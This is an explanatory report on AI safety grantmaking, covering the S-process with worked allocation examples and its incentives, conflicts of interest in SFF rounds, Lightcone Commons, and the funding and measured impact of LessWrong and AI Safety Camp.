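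SFF also tried again to fund work outside AI. It planned three extra rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each worth an estimated $2 million to $4 million, with results due by the end of November 2026. At the top of those estimates, the three would total $12 million, less than a fifth of the main round. SFF described them as a way to support work that earlier rounds had often missed.

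Tallinn and Moskovitz are also among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, the platform that will distribute most of the LTFF's remaining money. Its team traces its methods partly to their work with SFC and Critch, so Tallinn's way of giving has spread beyond his own fund.

A fall in the value of AI companies could threaten several of these sources at once. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen suspects that both Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes depend heavily on AI, and asks what would happen to AI safety funding if the leading companies lost most of their value. One person Chen consulted suggested that the loss might matter less than it seems, because safety work would be less urgent if AI progress had stalled. But a charity that had hired staff on the basis of a large grant would still need another the following year.

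## The S-process, step by step

In each 2021 round, six recommenders rated the applicants numerically rather than voting on which to fund. A program then used the ratings to divide the money from Tallinn and the other donors to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The "S" in S-process stands for "simulation", because recommenders and funders could change a number and see how the grants would change before anyone committed to them. SFF used a spreadsheet for this in late 2019 and had an app by 2021.

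### From invitation to payment

Zvi Mowshowitz was a recommender in the second half of 2021 and published a detailed description of that round soon afterwards. It went roughly like this:

1. Tallinn chose possible recommenders and asked whether they were willing. He wanted a range of views and a mix of new and returning people, and made the final selection partly at random.
2. Organisations applied by 23 August. Recommenders could consider late applications or ignore them, and could invite other groups to apply.
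3. At a first meeting, the recommenders voted on one another's conflicts of interest and discussed who would investigate which applicants.
4. Each recommender rated the applicants, looked into some of them more closely, and kept revising the ratings.
5. At two more long meetings, with an optional one in between, the recommenders discussed the disagreements that seemed most likely to change a grant. Their ratings became final at the end of the last meeting.
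6. The funders decided how much money to entrust to each recommender. One former participant recalls that funders read the recommenders' notes and reviewed recordings of their discussions.
7. The program calculated the grants. The funders could still adjust them before paying the charities.

Tallinn's aim was long-term survival and flourishing, which the recommenders could interpret in their own way. Mowshowitz felt that the funders wanted him both to use his own judgement and to pursue their values, and that he had to balance the two.

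### Three numbers for each applicant

A recommender describes each applicant with a marginal value function, a curve that gives the value of the next dollar at each level of funding. Three settings fix the curve. The recommender enters the value of the first dollar, the last useful dollar (the sum beyond which more money would achieve nothing), and how far the curve between them bends. The default is a straight line. If F is the value of the first dollar and L is the last useful dollar, then after the applicant has received x dollars, the next one is worth:

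F × (1 − x/L)

For example, suppose the first dollar is worth 10 and the last useful dollar is the 400,000th. After $100,000 the next dollar is worth 7.5, and after $200,000 it is worth 5. The units are arbitrary and only show how a recommender compares one applicant with another.

Funders draw the same kind of curve for each recommender to show how much they value letting that person direct the next dollar. In the second half of 2021, the most influential recommender directed about twice as much money to applicants as the least influential one.

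The program then simulates the recommenders spending their budgets. They take turns, each placing $1,000 at a time with the applicant whose next dollar they value most. Money from one recommender moves an applicant further along everyone's curves, so the others become less inclined to add to it. Money placed with an imaginary applicant called "hold" goes back to the funders for later rounds.

### A worked example

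Suppose there are two recommenders, R and S, and three applicants. All the curves are straight lines.

| Recommender | Budget | Applicant | Value of first dollar | Last useful dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | $300,000 | A | 10 | $400,000 |
| R | | B | 6 | $300,000 |
| S | $100,000 | C | 8 | $200,000 |
| S | | A | 5 | $400,000 |

R starts with A because A's first dollar is worth 10 and B's is worth 6. Once A has received $160,000, its next dollar is also worth 6, and R begins allocating money to B. From then on, R divides the money so that the next dollar is worth the same at both.

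S gives to C on every turn. After 100 turns S has spent the whole budget, and C's next dollar is worth 4 to S. By then R has given A $100,000, which has lowered the value of A's next dollar to S from 5 to 3.75. S therefore never gives A anything.

R still has $200,000 to spend. If a and b are the final grants to A and B in thousands of dollars, R's money runs out when:

10 × (1 − a/400) = 6 × (1 − b/300), with a + b = 300

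The solution is about $222,000 for A and $78,000 for B.

Taking turns affects the result. If S had to spend everything before R started, S would give A about $19,000, and C would get only $81,000. The "hold" option can also change the result. If S valued every dollar saved for a later round at 5, S would stop funding C at $75,000 and return the other $25,000.

An obvious alternative is to average the two recommenders' curves, counting an applicant that one of them did not rate as worth zero to that person. The first dollar would then be worth 7.5 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C. Spending the same $400,000 wherever the average is highest gives a different result:

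| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | $222,000 | $78,000 | $100,000 |
| Averaging | $269,000 | $54,000 | $77,000 |

A is the only applicant that both recommenders like, and it gains $47,000 from averaging. B and C have one supporter each, and both lose money.

The difference grows with the size of the group. Suppose five recommenders share R's views and split R's $300,000, while S still has $100,000. Taking turns gives the same grants as before, because S's valuations alone still decide where S's money goes. With averaging, C's first dollar is worth 8 to S and nothing to the other five, an average of 1.3. Dollars to A and B average more than that until the money runs out, so C gets nothing.

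Taking turns also removes one incentive to exaggerate. If R doubles every number, R's preferences stay in the same order and the grants do not change. With averaging, the same doubling would cut C's grant from $77,000 to about $11,000.

### One enthusiast is enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund intended this result. It designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable, and it warns readers not to treat its list of grants as the group's average opinion. The LTFF's managers had changed their scoring in April 2019 for a similar reason.

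The drawback is that one person's mistake is also enough. Mowshowitz cited this as an example of the unilateralist's curse, the danger that when any member of a group can act alone, the one who most overestimates an idea will be the one to act. Suppose a project is harmful, and each of six recommenders independently has a one-in-five chance of mistaking it for an excellent one. The chance that at least one of them will make that mistake is 74 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent for a majority of four or more.

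But the same figures apply to an excellent project whose merits only one recommender in five can see. A majority rule would almost always reject it. The better rule therefore depends on whether a funder worries more about funding harmful projects or missing unusual good ones. A reader of Mowshowitz's account argued that people who expect things to go badly for the world should want bets with more variable results, but that most group decision methods make results less variable.

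The recommenders' discussions reduce the danger of funding a harmful project, since people often drop a project when colleagues explain why it could do harm. The ratings do not help, because the lowest is zero, so a recommender who thinks a project is disastrous has the same effect on the calculation as one who thinks it is useless. Mowshowitz proposed letting recommenders enter negative ratings that everyone could see. The program would not subtract them automatically, and each recommender would decide how much weight to give their colleagues' negative ratings.

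Taking turns also makes it possible to gain by misstating preferences. Suppose T and U have $100,000 each, and both think G is the best applicant and needs exactly $100,000. T's second choice is P and U's is Q. If both are honest, they each pay half of G's grant and have $50,000 left, so P and Q get $50,000 each. If T pretends to prefer P, U pays for all of G, T's full $100,000 goes to P, and Q gets nothing.

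Mowshowitz saw many opportunities of this kind, especially near the end, when recommenders could see roughly what each change would do. He thought he and his colleagues largely resisted the temptation. They also had reason to be careful, because a funder who noticed such tactics could give a recommender less money to direct or not invite them again. Mowshowitz also thought that a group most recommenders would support on their own should get its money first, so that nobody had to worry about who would pay for it.

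### The reward for a large request

A simpler way for applicants to gain is to persuade the recommender that they could use more money. With straight-line curves, a grant depends on how much money the project could use as well as on how good it is. Suppose the money runs out when an applicant's next dollar is worth half as much as its first. An applicant that could use $200,000 gets $100,000. If the recommender believes it could use $400,000, it gets $200,000.

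This creates a problem for a recommender who thinks a group needs exactly $200,000. Entering $200,000 gives the group too little. Entering $400,000 gives it the right amount if funding stops at half the first dollar's value, but $300,000 if there is more money and funding stops at a quarter. The recommender can bend the curve so that the value stays high almost to the end and then drops sharply. Mowshowitz considered this a trick, because the curve then shows the grant the recommender wants instead of how valuable they think the money would be. When he wrote, SFF planned to let recommenders draw any curve that never rises.

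He advised applicants to ask for a lot if they could make a believable case for spending it. The Topos Institute, a mathematical research group, received $450,000, and he regretted not giving it more. He blamed the default curves and the institute's decision to ask for only a reasonable amount.

Large grants can also lead a charity to expand too fast, because having money left over may make it harder to raise more. The recommenders told a few recipients not to feel obliged to spend their grants soon. Mowshowitz did not know whether this would help, since a charity might still expect other donors to reward it for growing.

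Recommenders were not always candid with their numbers either. Mowshowitz believed that the best applicants were probably many times better than the merely good ones, but nobody entered ratings that far apart. If R valued A's first dollar at 600 instead of 10, all of R's $300,000 would go to A and none to B. Recommenders used the numbers mainly to rank applicants, so the curves contained less information than their precision suggested.

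### Legibility, insiders and effective altruism

Mowshowitz thought the round had more money than good applicants. He believed any recommender with sole control of the $9.6 million would have returned a substantial part of it. Together they spent nearly all of it, because each liked some projects that the others did not. An applicant therefore had to convince only one recommender that it was better than nothing, and recommenders mostly looked for reasons to say no. They asked whether the group fitted a familiar cause, whether anyone knew its staff and whether anything about it made them uneasy.

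This favoured work that was "legible", meaning that a busy outsider could easily see how it was supposed to do good. Mowshowitz complained that several AI safety applicants mainly wrote papers showing that safety is expensive and that competitors will be tempted to skimp on it. Recommenders were more willing than he was to accept such papers as useful. A difficult project that would probably fail was at a disadvantage, even if its success would have done far more good.

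People with connections had an advantage because they knew that SFF existed and what it wanted, recommenders could judge them without hours of research, and they seemed safe to fund. Mowshowitz attributed much of this advantage to recommenders' lack of time. One recommender usually investigated an applicant for a few hours while the others relied on old impressions, and some six- and seven-figure grants had remarkably little research behind them. He suggested hiring assistants to do a preliminary check on every applicant and answer recommenders' questions, although he worried that the assistants might favour whatever was easiest to check.

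Mowshowitz also thought that effective altruism had largely captured the round, even though SFF has no formal connection with the movement. He wrote that most of the money went to applicants with the movement's branding in their titles. These titles usually included the name of the charity that would receive the grant. The published list roughly supports his claim. Five recipients received a combined $4.8 million, half of the total, through charities with "effective altruism" in their names. He also counted Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, and including it raises the share to 59 per cent. But a fiscal sponsor's name is weak evidence of a group's outlook, and a fund concerned with existential risk would probably have supported some of these groups under any name.

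Mowshowitz was particularly suspicious of projects whose main purpose was to gain money or influence for people like the recommenders. He opposed two applicants that wanted to persuade company founders or heirs to give money away, and neither received anything. A few months earlier, a partly different group of recommenders had backed Generation Pledge, which also works with heirs. SFF gave $699,000 to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement. He thought this was far too much, although a question of his had persuaded a colleague to fund it at that level.

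Some readers thought Mowshowitz was too harsh or inconsistent. One said phrases like "deeply, deeply wrong" would make people forget that he also considered the movement unusually good. Mowshowitz replied that an institution can be excellent and still have a serious fault. Another reader pointed out that Lightcone, which Mowshowitz admired, seemed to be a clear case of people building a community for others like themselves. Mowshowitz had already warned readers not to treat him as objective about Lightcone.

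One applicant with less standing among the recommenders was ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. Some recommenders questioned its ability to grow, and some thought it was time to leave the subject to academics. They also found a fault in its estimate of the risk of nuclear war. ALLFED had averaged several estimates of the yearly risk and used the result for every future year, even though each year without a nuclear war makes the lower estimates more likely to be right.

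Suppose the yearly risk of war is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 1 per cent. The chance of war over ten years is 89 per cent at the higher rate and 10 per cent at the lower, which averages to about 49 per cent. Averaging the yearly risks first, to 10.5 per cent, and compounding that over ten years gives 67 per cent, which is too high.

ALLFED had been told about the problem but had not changed its figures, which several recommenders took as a sign of carelessness or dishonesty. Mowshowitz was more forgiving. He thought funders who reward big numbers should expect to receive them, and that many Open Philanthropy analyses would fail an equally strict check. By his own rough calculation, ALLFED was still a very good investment. It received one of the round's largest grants, though he thought the dispute had probably cost it money.

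After Mowshowitz published his account, ALLFED replied that its main source already accounted for the absence of nuclear war, so correcting for it again would count the same evidence twice. It added that the source covered only wars that begin with a false alarm between the United States and Russia. Mowshowitz and David Denkenberger of ALLFED then talked by phone for several hours. ALLFED lowered its estimate but still concluded that food research was a good use of money. Mowshowitz said he was satisfied and had no doubts about ALLFED's good faith.

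### Vetoes and disendorsements

In the early rounds, each recommender could veto SFF's official endorsement of a grant. This protected recommenders from seeming to approve of grants they opposed, but it also hid the most controversial grants from the public.

The recommenders in the second half of 2021 unanimously agreed to give up this veto. Mowshowitz explained that as long as he had it, readers would take his failure to use it as approval. He would have felt obliged to use it against the AI Objectives Institute, which received $485,000 and was the only recipient he considered actively harmful. He believed it wanted to use AI to impose a political programme. One of its founders replied that it was trying to avoid taking political positions and had probably explained itself badly. Mowshowitz answered that in that case its public statements were highly misleading.

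Recommenders could also issue an ultimatum in an extreme case. Mowshowitz thought they would have done so if one particular applicant had been about to receive money, but he did not know whether it would have worked.

By 2024 SFF had a better arrangement, which let an enthusiastic recommender make a controversial grant while showing readers that it was controversial. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) marks a grant with an asterisk for each recommender who wished to disown it publicly. The Charter Cities Institute's $119,000 grant has two asterisks.

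### Anonymity and conflicts of interest

Readers usually can't see who the objectors were, because recommenders can remain anonymous. Five of the six agreed to be named in late 2019, four of six in the first half of 2021, three of six in the second half, and six of twelve in 2024. Recommenders may publish their own ratings if they don't identify anonymous colleagues and respect applicants' privacy. Anonymity makes it easier to turn down a friend and may protect recommenders from lobbying, but it prevents outsiders from checking which recommenders had ties to recipients.

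According to Mowshowitz, recommenders in his round declared their conflicts of interest, and the group voted on them. A person with a conflict could answer colleagues' questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not direct money to that applicant. Mowshowitz had to withdraw from decisions on Lightcone because he wrote for LessWrong and had close friends there. He believed this cost Lightcone a good deal of money but eventually agreed that withdrawing was right.

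Both 2021 rounds funded the organisation of one of their recommenders, Oliver Habryka. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $1,055,000 for LessWrong in the first round, and Lightcone received $880,000 in the second. Under the rule, neither Habryka nor Mowshowitz could direct money to Lightcone in the second round, so Lightcone's grants must have depended on the other four recommenders and the funders' own adjustments. Both rounds also funded the LTFF, where Habryka was a manager.

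A recommender who withdraws from judging their own organisation can no longer favour it directly. However, the colleagues who judge it have spent many hours working with that recommender and may want his or her support for projects they care about. The withdrawn recommender also keeps a full budget for other applicants. If Habryka funded a group that his colleagues also liked, they had more money left for everything else, including Lightcone, even if nobody intended this. Withdrawal has less effect than it would in a vote, because one enthusiastic colleague can replace the missing support.

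Andrew Critch received $898,000 in the first round of 2021. He was a named recommender in 2019 but is not among the four named in early 2021, and nothing in the announcement suggests that he was one of the two anonymous ones. A rule that tells recommenders to withdraw does not address the influence of someone who, like him, helped create the process and knows the main funder well.

SFF's announcements for the two 2021 rounds list the recommenders who agreed to be named, but don't mention conflicts of interest or recusals. Tallinn could ask about these in private, but rejected applicants and outside donors could not. A short note beside each grant, like those the LTFF often published, would have shown them who had recused themselves.

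### Tracks, speculation grants and matching

SFF and others later used the S-process in several new ways. Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme whose awards SFF counted in its 2023 total, also used it. Habryka helped to run Lightspeed, which was also open to individuals.

In 2024 SFF divided its twelve recommenders into a Main Track of six, a Freedom Track of three and a Fairness Track of three. Freedom Track recommenders looked for work that protects free speech, privacy and self-government from concentrated power. Fairness Track recommenders focused on monopoly, discrimination and people who might be left out of the benefits of AI. Every track could fund any eligible applicant.

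SFF also added a simulated recommender whose curves were the equally weighted average of everyone else's. It directed $1.7 million, or 9 per cent of the recommended total. The table gives five of the results.

| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS Research | $639,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Topos Institute | $0 | $213,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Brown University AI Governance Lab | $0 | $0 | $326,000 | $0 |
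| The Future Society | $0 | $0 | $0 | $97,000 |
| Model Evaluation and Threat Research | $166,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $36,000 |

Three groups, including The Future Society, received money only from the average. They presumably had moderate support from several people but were nobody's first choice, and such applicants lose when recommenders take turns. MATS had strong support on the Main Track but got nothing from the average, perhaps because it had already received most of what the recommenders thought it could use. The Brown laboratory would probably have received little or nothing without the Fairness Track. The choice of recommenders therefore affects the result at least as much as the arithmetic.

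SFF also began to count speculation grants, the quick awards that usually admit an applicant to a round, toward what the applicant receives from that round. If the recommended amount is larger than the earlier award, SFF pays the difference. If it is smaller, the applicant keeps the earlier award and gets nothing more. A laboratory at the Australian National University that studies machine intelligence and ethics had already received $480,000 in speculation grants when the 2024 round produced a recommendation of only $32,000. Applicants can therefore plan around money they already have, but SFF cannot use the round to correct a speculation grant that was too generous.

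Since SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025, an organization that the recommenders support may need outside donations to receive the full sum. At a two-to-one rate, for instance, a donation of $10,000 releases $20,000 from SFF's funder, up to the limit of the pledge.

### The strain of 2026

The basic method has changed little since 2021, but the number of applicants has grown. Recommenders in the main 2026 round had more than 200 applications, even after the speculation grants had filtered out others. SFF expected each recommender to spend about 30 hours on the round, which is about nine minutes per application if none of that time goes to meetings. SFF requires them only to skim each one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, wrote that he had often spent far longer than 30 hours and still felt short of time. He had better software and AI tools than in 2021, and the applicants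 were much stronger, but he thought the process was breaking down under the workload.

Another recommender in that round was more critical. *SFF is very suboptimal* calls the process slow and the experience bad for both applicants and recommenders. It rates the decisions as moderately good, and estimates that they probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. That is one person's guess, made before SFF announced the grants. Ethan Ashkie, who runs SFC, the company behind the software, replied to the post. Mowshowitz accepted the specific criticisms in what was apparently the same post, but still thought well of SFF overall.

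*Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, introduced by Chen, covers Habryka's plans to improve AI safety funding with a better S-process platform. Those plans led to Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in 2026 with a first round of about $20 million.

In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) invites anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year to join the platform as a funder. Funders can follow the platform's evaluators, bring their own or choose recipients directly. It also accepts applications from individuals and companies, and there are no vetoes. Habryka hoped to hold a round every three months, whereas a full SFF round takes six to eight months. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their subject, as Mowshowitz planned to do as an evaluator in the first round, so they should have more time for the others.

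*Lightcone Commons* also promises to help funders split the cost of projects that several of them like. The turn-taking already does this, as when T and U each paid half of G's grant. But a funder can still pretend to be less interested and let somebody else pay. Mowshowitz reports that Habryka considers the method imperfect but good enough for people to take part honestly, and adds that anyone who tried to exploit it would be easy to spot. Exploitation is more likely to be easy to spot among a few people who know one another than on a platform open to any rich donor who can be trusted with confidential information.

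Evaluators earn 2 per cent of the money they recommend, and the platform takes 3 per cent. On $20 million, that would be $400,000 for the evaluators and $600,000 for the platform. The pay may let evaluators spend more time on each decision, which Mowshowitz said in 2021 would be expensive. But evaluators presumably earn nothing on money they advise a funder to keep for a later round, so the fee gives them a reason to recommend more grants even when the applicants are weak.

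## Paying for shared infrastructure: LessWrong 2.0 and AI Safety Camp

Lightcone Commons can take a percentage of the money that passes through it. LessWrong, an older project by the same team, has no such income because reading and posting are free. AI Safety Camp, where volunteers try out research in small teams, has also relied on donations. Both projects support other people's work and have had trouble finding funders.

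### Why nobody pays for a forum

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone out. Articles on a forum meet the first condition, but the forum could keep people out by charging for access. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, wrote in its December 2025 appeal to donors that the site costs more than $1 million a year and has between 3,000 and 30,000 active users. Charging each user $33 to $333 a year would raise $1 million, but it would turn away students and curious strangers, the people a site that introduces a neglected subject most needs to reach.

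At about $2 per thousand views, advertising on LessWrong's 20 million page views a year would bring in only $40,000. Lightcone estimates that buying the same attention through advertisements would cost between $4 million and $40 million. Advertisers pay for the chance to sell something, so they would pay nothing extra for a reader who comes to understand AI better.

The remaining option is gifts, but every reader can hope that somebody else will give. One researcher donated $3,000, choosing the amount so that the site would have roughly enough if all its users followed the same policy, which most do not. Lightcone also offers donors private rewards: a T-shirt for more than $1,000, a plaque for more than $2,000, and a meeting room or gazebo with the donor's name on it for more than $20,000.

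A training camp could charge for its limited places, but many applicants are students or between jobs, and much of the benefit goes to others. An organisation that hires a former participant gains a better researcher but has no reason to pay the camp, because it can hire that person anyway.

Funders also have to decide before they can see results, which usually appear years later in somebody else's work. In their papers, researchers credit their co-authors but seldom the website where they first read about the subject. Even people who worked together can disagree about credit. In 2025 Lightcone designed the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how advanced AI might develop. Lightcone claims about 30 per cent of the credit for the scenario's impact, while the team that wrote it puts Lightcone's share closer to 15 per cent.

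### The relaunch of 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and AI made LessWrong popular, but by 2015 the site had only a fraction of its former activity, according to its entry on the EA Forum. Oliver Habryka thought the main cause was that nobody had the authority, time and money to fix its problems. He had put off working on them for months himself because he vaguely expected another project, Arbital, to solve them. Everyone could leave the job to someone else, so LessWrong was short of volunteers and later had trouble raising money.

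LessWrong's old software, a modified copy of Reddit's code from 2008, made the site harder to repair. Adding a simple feature could take weeks of getting permissions and then training a new contractor. Habryka spent four months in 2017 writing a replacement, and Ben Pace helped him run the project. A user known as Vaniver, who helped part-time from MIRI, had the final say over the site. CFAR provided a legal home and did the accounts. The team had $90,000, with $80,000 from CEA's EA Grants programme and $10,000 from Eric Rogstad, who also helped with the software.

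The new site opened for public testing on 20 September 2017. The team promised to let users vote on whether to move to it permanently. *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* explained that LessWrong would probably become an archive if they voted no. The relaunch went ahead.

The main change Habryka planned was to have users post to their own pages, from which moderators and trusted members could promote the best articles to the front page. On the old site, a newcomer's clumsy first essay appeared beside the best work, which embarrassed good writers and drove some of them to their own blogs. Habryka did not want to stop beginners from writing, because he thought people learn a difficult subject partly by having bad ideas and hearing why they are bad.

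### From $90,000 to millions

The table lists the main grants to LessWrong and, from autumn 2021, to Lightcone Infrastructure, as the team renamed itself when it broadened its work.

| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | EA Grants and Eric Rogstad | $90,000 |
| By March 2018 | Tallinn, through BERI | $100,000 |
| First half of 2020 | SFF | About $400,000 |
| April 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $300,000 |
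| First half of 2021 | Tallinn, through SFF | $1,055,000 |
| May 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $460,000 |
| Second half of 2021 | Tallinn ($380,000) and the Casey and Family Foundation ($500,000), through SFF | $880,000 |
| By July 2022 | The Future Fund | $2 million |
| September 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $4.5 million over two years |
| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $2.96 million over two years |

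The figure for early 2020 is what remains of the EA Forum's total for SFF after subtracting the two grants of 2021.

Open Philanthropy also funded the site. Good Ventures' *LessWrong — General Support* (2020) explains that the first grant also covered the team's work on other community websites, and Good Ventures' *LessWrong — General Support (2021)* (2021) gives the same purpose for the second. In 2021, however, SFF's donors gave more than four times as much as Open Philanthropy. SFF lists CFAR as the charity that received the $1,055,000 on LessWrong's behalf, and again as the receiving charity for Lightcone in the second round, so four years after the relaunch the project had millions of dollars but no charity of its own. Habryka was a recommender in both rounds but had to stay out of decisions on his own project.

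Open Philanthropy then became the largest funder. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* describes two grants totalling $4.5 million over two years, for projects that included LessWrong and a shared office for people working on the long-term future. The grants averaged $2.25 million a year, 25 times the 2017 budget.

The next award was smaller. Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure — General Support (2023)* (2023) divides it into $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else. Open Philanthropy was therefore already withdrawing from part of Lightcone's work while continuing to fund the forum.

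### What the money built

Besides LessWrong, Habryka's team built the AI Alignment Forum for technical work on AI safety. The team estimated that in 2017 a newcomer needed more than 200 hours to learn the field from public material, if it was possible at all, because much of the knowledge passed through conversations with a few researchers. By 2020, they thought 20 to 30 hours with the best articles was enough for many people to get started. Rohin Shah, who later worked at DeepMind, wrote in 2020 that the forum had raised the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10. People outside the team wrote most of those articles unpaid, so the grants paid for a place to publish, editing and moderation rather than the research itself.

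Much of the team's work is invisible to readers. In 2025 Lightcone rewrote a lot of LessWrong's underlying code, which took about eight months of staff time, or about $150,000 in pay at the average team salary of roughly $230,000 that one commenter calculated. New submissions more than tripled, and many broke the site's rules on AI-generated text. Submitting is free, but the site has to check every submission. Lightcone built new tools that cut moderators' processing time by about 40 per cent.

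Lightcone also turned a property in Berkeley into Lighthaven, a conference campus of about 30,000 square feet. It asked organisations it knew well to name the most they would pay to use the venue, then charged a price halfway between that figure and its own extra cost. For example, if an event costs Lightcone $100,000 and the organiser would pay up to $200,000, the price is $150,000. On average, organisers said the venue was worth about twice what it cost Lightcone to host them. This is some evidence that Lighthaven is useful, although organisers had a reason to name a low figure, since a higher one would raise their price. LessWrong has no paying customers, so there is no similar evidence of its value.

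### What the usage figures show

Lightcone Infrastructure counted 4.2 million users and 22 million page views on LessWrong in 2025. It reported almost twice as many users as in earlier years and about 65 per cent more views, but thought automated visits by AI agents had exaggerated the increase about twofold. For a year earlier, it estimated that 3 million users spent a total of 12 million minutes on the site. That averages four minutes each over the year, so probably the typical visitor looks at one page and leaves, and a much smaller group does most of the reading.

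Traffic is a poor measure of LessWrong's value, given that audience. If LessWrong matters, it is probably because a few hundred readers changed their careers or their research. Nuño Sempere concluded in a 2021 evaluation, quoted on the EA Forum, that the community had recovered from its decline, but a recovery in activity doesn't show that the activity did any good.

Open Philanthropy's surveys provide more direct evidence. It surveyed about 200 people in 2020 and about 350 in 2023, most of them doing work it considered promising, and asked what had helped them enter the field or do better work. In the first survey, it weighted the answers by how valuable it expected each person's work to be, then compared each programme's score with its cost. LessWrong cost $46 per point of impact, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours and $273 for CFAR. Only SPARC, a summer programme that relied largely on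 volunteers, did better, at $9.

The second survey gave only the number of times respondents named each programme among their most important influences. Lightcone divided these numbers by rough budgets:

| Programme | Mentions | Mentions per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | 6.8 |
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | 5.0 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 | 3.6 |

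Habryka called this an abuse of the numbers. Small changes in the budgets would reorder the first two rows. The count leaves out 45 mentions of Yudkowsky's own writing, much of which is on LessWrong but dates from long before the relaunch.

Eli Rose, who had evaluated Lightcone at Open Philanthropy, thought the surveys were good evidence of a large effect but raised three difficulties. Open Philanthropy had surveyed people already doing well in the field, so it was unlikely to hear from anyone the site had harmed or put off. The same discussions might have taken place on another platform. A site whose users write most of the content may also run nearly as well on a smaller budget. Rose guessed that the value of extra money falls three to ten times more steeply at LessWrong than at many other grantees, but called the figure very made-up. If the next million dollars did only a third as much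 as the average million, Lightcone would have 2.3 mentions per million, fewer than the average for any other programme in the table.

Some donors agreed that keeping the site running was different from improving it. One researcher who used LessWrong every day thought it a clear success but doubted that new features were worth paying for, then became more optimistic after comparing the site with earlier versions. A harsher critic argued that LessWrong drew good writers away from independent blogs, which reached more people, and that weighting votes by a user's standing encouraged groupthink. The surveys cannot settle this because they do not show what readers would have found elsewhere.

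### How AI Safety Camp works

AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, is for beginners. Established researchers have little time to supervise them, so the camp puts beginners into teams and gives each team a narrow research question. In his LTFF application for the third camp, held near Madrid in April 2019, Johannes Heidecke described several weeks of online work followed by nine days together. Outside experts helped choose questions that a team could answer in that time. Later camps ran entirely online.

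The LTFF gave Heidecke $25,000, and Habryka explained the decision in EA Funds' report on that round. Former participants had spoken well of the camp, and people in Europe had few other ways to start work on AI safety. But Habryka was not sure he had seen significant results from the first two camps, and he had read that conflicts between participants had spoiled the experience for many of them. He also worried that the camp might become the centre of the field in Europe without being good enough for that role.

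Nicole Ross of CEA, who had considered funding the camp from EA Grants, had similar concerns. An unusually able participant might conclude from weaker teammates that the whole field was poor. A residential event also carries a risk of harassment, which takes skill to handle. Habryka wanted to talk with the organisers much more before renewing the grant, but expected the benefits to be large compared with the cost.

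The LTFF supported the camp again in late 2019. In the second half of 2021, Tallinn gave the camp $130,000 through SFF, about a seventh of what Lightcone received in the same round. SFF lists Rethink Charity as the recipient, so the camp also relied on another charity to hold its funds.

### What became of the participants

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* provides the fullest evidence on participants' later careers. The camp's organisers commissioned it, and both of Arb's directors had attended the camp. Sam Holton led the study and investigated independently, but the directors and the organisers could comment before publication.

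Holton's team looked up the careers of 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all online and long enough ago for later work to have appeared. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp and had published something afterwards, apart from their camp project and its follow-ups. The team then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related subject, which left eight people, or 7.9 per cent of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

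In a separate survey, 4 of 24 respondents (17 per cent) said the camp had been pivotal to their starting alignment research, and another 8 said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was not pivotal for any of the other 225 people in the survey's total of 249, the share falls to 1.6 per cent. Arb put most weight on the career data and settled on a range of 5 to 10 per cent, which it thought was about 70 per cent likely to be right.

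A camp for 100 people cost between $60,000 and $300,000, or $600 to $3,000 per participant. The cost of each new researcher then depends on both uncertain figures:

| Cost of the camp | If 10 per cent become researchers | If 5 per cent do |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

Arb used the two middle figures, $12,000 and $30,000, as its main estimate. It also calculated from the LTFF's database that a grant for someone to study AI safety cost about $53,000 a year. The camp looks cheaper, even if we generously assume that every study grant produces a researcher who would not otherwise have worked in the field.

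This comparison rests on only 8 successes among 101 people, which is compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15 per cent. There was no comparison group, so the team had to judge who would have entered this fast-growing field without the camp. Arb could not assess how good the new researchers' work was. One of its examples of a typical researcher from the camp was its own co-founder, Gavin Leech.

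The camp's price is also only the first part of what AI safety funders spend on a participant. One participant left a job, spent four months on study and a camp project, went through two stages of MATS, and then worked independently for about a year on grants that would last another eight and a half months. Funders paid for the camp, MATS and the grants.

Even so, two former participants founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and four others took jobs there. Another participant, Fabien Roger, joined Redwood Research, also an AI safety group. Teams that continued their projects raised about $600,000 from other funders, with a median first grant of $20,000. Holton had expected nearly all participants to be already on their way into the field, and was surprised by how many credited the camp.

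Readers of the study doubted that one figure could describe every camp. One recalled that the 2018 camp had accepted about 80 per cent of applicants, compared with about 3 per cent for MATS in 2023. A programme that accepts most applicants gives a chance to people a selective one would miss, but its average results will look worse. The same reader said that the camp's main benefit was encouraging people to take up the work at all, and guessed that this effect was 20 times stronger in person. If so, moving online made the camp cheaper and safer but weakened the encouragement that had helped some people most.

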